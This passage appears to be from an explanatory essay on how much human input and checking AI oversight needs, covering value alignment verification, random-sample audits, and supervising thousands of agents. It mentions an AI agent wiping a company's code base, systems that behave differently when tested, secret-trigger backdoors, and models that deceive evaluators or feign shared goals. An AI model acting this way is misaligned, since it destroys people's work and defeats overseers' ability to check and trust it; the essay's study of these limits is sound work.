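The old code and tests supplied most of the specification by volume, but Sumner had to supply the project's purpose and decide what counted as an acceptable translation. Someone who wants a new kind of program may have neither code nor tests to point to. The shop owner is in between. Past refund decisions may cover most cases, but they may include some that the owner regrets.

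### Leaving decisions until they come up

The owner can also wait to decide on a policy until a customer raises it. If each customer question involves a random one of the 40 policies, the first 30 questions will involve about 21 different policies on average, so the assistant needs about 21 bits from the owner instead of 40.

Waiting saves far more when policies have many exceptions. If each policy depends on ten facts, covering every case in advance takes 40,960 bits, but the first 1,000 customer questions need at most 1,000 of them. Many of the other cases may never occur, and the owner can answer better with a real customer in mind.

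But the customer has to wait for an answer, and the owner has to be available. The assistant also has to recognise that it doesn't know what the owner wants, because an overconfident assistant will go ahead without asking.

Alternatively, the assistant can act first and let the owner correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with simulated users who could correct an unsatisfactory answer. With a small Llama model, their assistant asked fewer questions when users could make corrections, and it needed fewer clarifications in total (answers plus corrections). All the other methods needed more.

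Acting without asking makes sense only when the person will notice a mistake and can easily undo it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which an AI agent wiped a company's code base during a test run. A correction afterwards tells the agent what the person wanted but doesn't by itself restore the code. The shop assistant could draft a reply without asking, since the owner can edit it, but should ask before deleting customer records.

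### Testing what the system understood

The simplest check is to have the assistant restate an instruction in more detail. If it restates the 30-day refund rule as "30 days from delivery", the owner can correct the starting date before any customer is affected. The restatement shows how the assistant interpreted the rule, but not whether the assistant will follow it.

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to test whether an AI system's values match a person's with as few questions as possible. They assumed that both the person and the system score outcomes as a weighted sum of the same known features. Asking which of two behaviours the system prefers rules out every set of weights that would give the wrong answer. Many questions rule out the same weights, so the tester can skip most of them.

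In one example, a robot on an island should reach a goal, avoid unnecessary steps on land and stay out of the water. Two questions are enough to test it: would it rather reach the goal than keep walking, and would it rather walk on land than enter the water? A robot that answers both correctly will choose the right routes on this island if it always acts on the preferences it reports.

A test like this needs less information than teaching because it only has to show whether the system's values fit the person's, while teaching has to convey the values themselves. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues built tests from up to 100 preferences given by a simulated person. One six-question test classified every system correctly. A pilot test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

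Six answers to such questions carry at most 6 bits, and a system that answered at random would pass one time in 64. The test can be this short because its conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions. If the tester can't rely on them and can only observe the system's actions, no number of correct actions proves that the system will always act correctly. Brown and colleagues point out that the system might choose differently the next time it faces the same situation.

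### How much a random check can show

Without those assumptions, the owner can estimate how often the assistant makes mistakes by checking a random sample of its work. An assistant that makes mistakes in 1% of cases passes 300 random checks with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if the owner finds no mistakes in 300 checks, a failure rate of 1% or more is unlikely.

| How often the system fails | Chance it passes 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching it | Time at three minutes per check |
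|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | About 300 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | About 30,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% | About 3 million | 150,000 hours |

The last row comes to 75 years of full-time work. These figures assume that the owner recognises every mistake. If the owner notices only half, they need about twice as many checks.

Random checks are a poor way to find rare failures, even very harmful ones. If customers report a burning product in one of every 100,000 messages, a random sample of 300 will almost certainly not include such a report. The owner can instead ask the assistant what it would do in that case, but this works only for dangers that someone has thought of.

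Deliberately concealed failures are even harder to detect. The calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. A system that can tell when it is being tested can pass all 300 checks, or 3 million, and then behave differently in real use. Someone could also train a system to misbehave only when its input contains a secret code. If the code is 40 random bits long, a million random guesses have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

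The owner can make concealment harder by checking a random sample of real work after it is finished, because the assistant can't predict which replies the owner will read. This doesn't help if the first failure does irreversible damage, or if the owner can't recognise the failure.

### One person and thousands of agents

As AI systems improve, they should need less explanation. *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* argues that the instruction to be "intent aligned", or to try to do what people want, carries very little information once a model is capable enough to understand exactly what it means. If so, developers could collect a small amount of human data and examine every item closely. A larger dataset would require them to delegate the work and guard against careless or malicious contributors.

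The post also gives reasons to expect the opposite. People will give more capable systems harder and more specialised tasks, which may need more explanation. Developers may also prefer to supervise each kind of task directly instead of relying on one general instruction. A commenter warns that a system that already understands what people want, but has different goals, could pretend to share theirs during training.

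More decisions can also come to depend on each bit of human input. Suppose one person supervises 30,000 agents at 10 bits per second. That is 36,000 bits an hour, or 1.2 bits per agent, enough to answer at most one yes-or-no question per agent every 50 minutes. If the person instead compared pairs of long answers at three minutes per pair, each agent would get one comparison every 1,500 hours.

This division applies only to instructions meant for particular agents. If all 30,000 agents work for the same shop, the owner can announce a refund policy once and every agent receives it. When something went wrong with his 64 agents, Sumner likewise usually changed the instructions for the whole process instead of correcting individual lines of code. But a shared instruction doesn't help an agent that needs to know about an unusual customer, and an error in it reaches every agent.

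Checking can't spread in the same way, because someone has to examine each result. Suppose each of the 30,000 agents makes 100 decisions an hour, or 3 million altogether. One person who takes three minutes per decision can check 20 an hour, or one in 150,000. Even if only one decision in a million failed, there would be three failures an hour, and the person would probably see none of them.

The results may also become harder to judge. The owner can tell whether a refund was right but may not know whether an agent negotiated a good shipping contract with another AI system. *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* warns that when people can't evaluate the work properly, training can reward a model for deceiving them, and that this gets worse as models become more capable.

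People can have other AI systems do some of the checking. In the Bun project, at least two copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. Sumner told them to look for reasons the code was wrong, and they found serious errors in code that compiled and looked plausible. The project added about a million lines, which would have taken about 2,800 hours to read at ten seconds a line. Sumner read many of them himself, but he also checked whether the reviewers were catching differences between the old code and the new. He could judge this because he knew the old code well and could compare the two side by side. When there is no earlier version, a supervisor needs another way to tell whether the reviewers are right.
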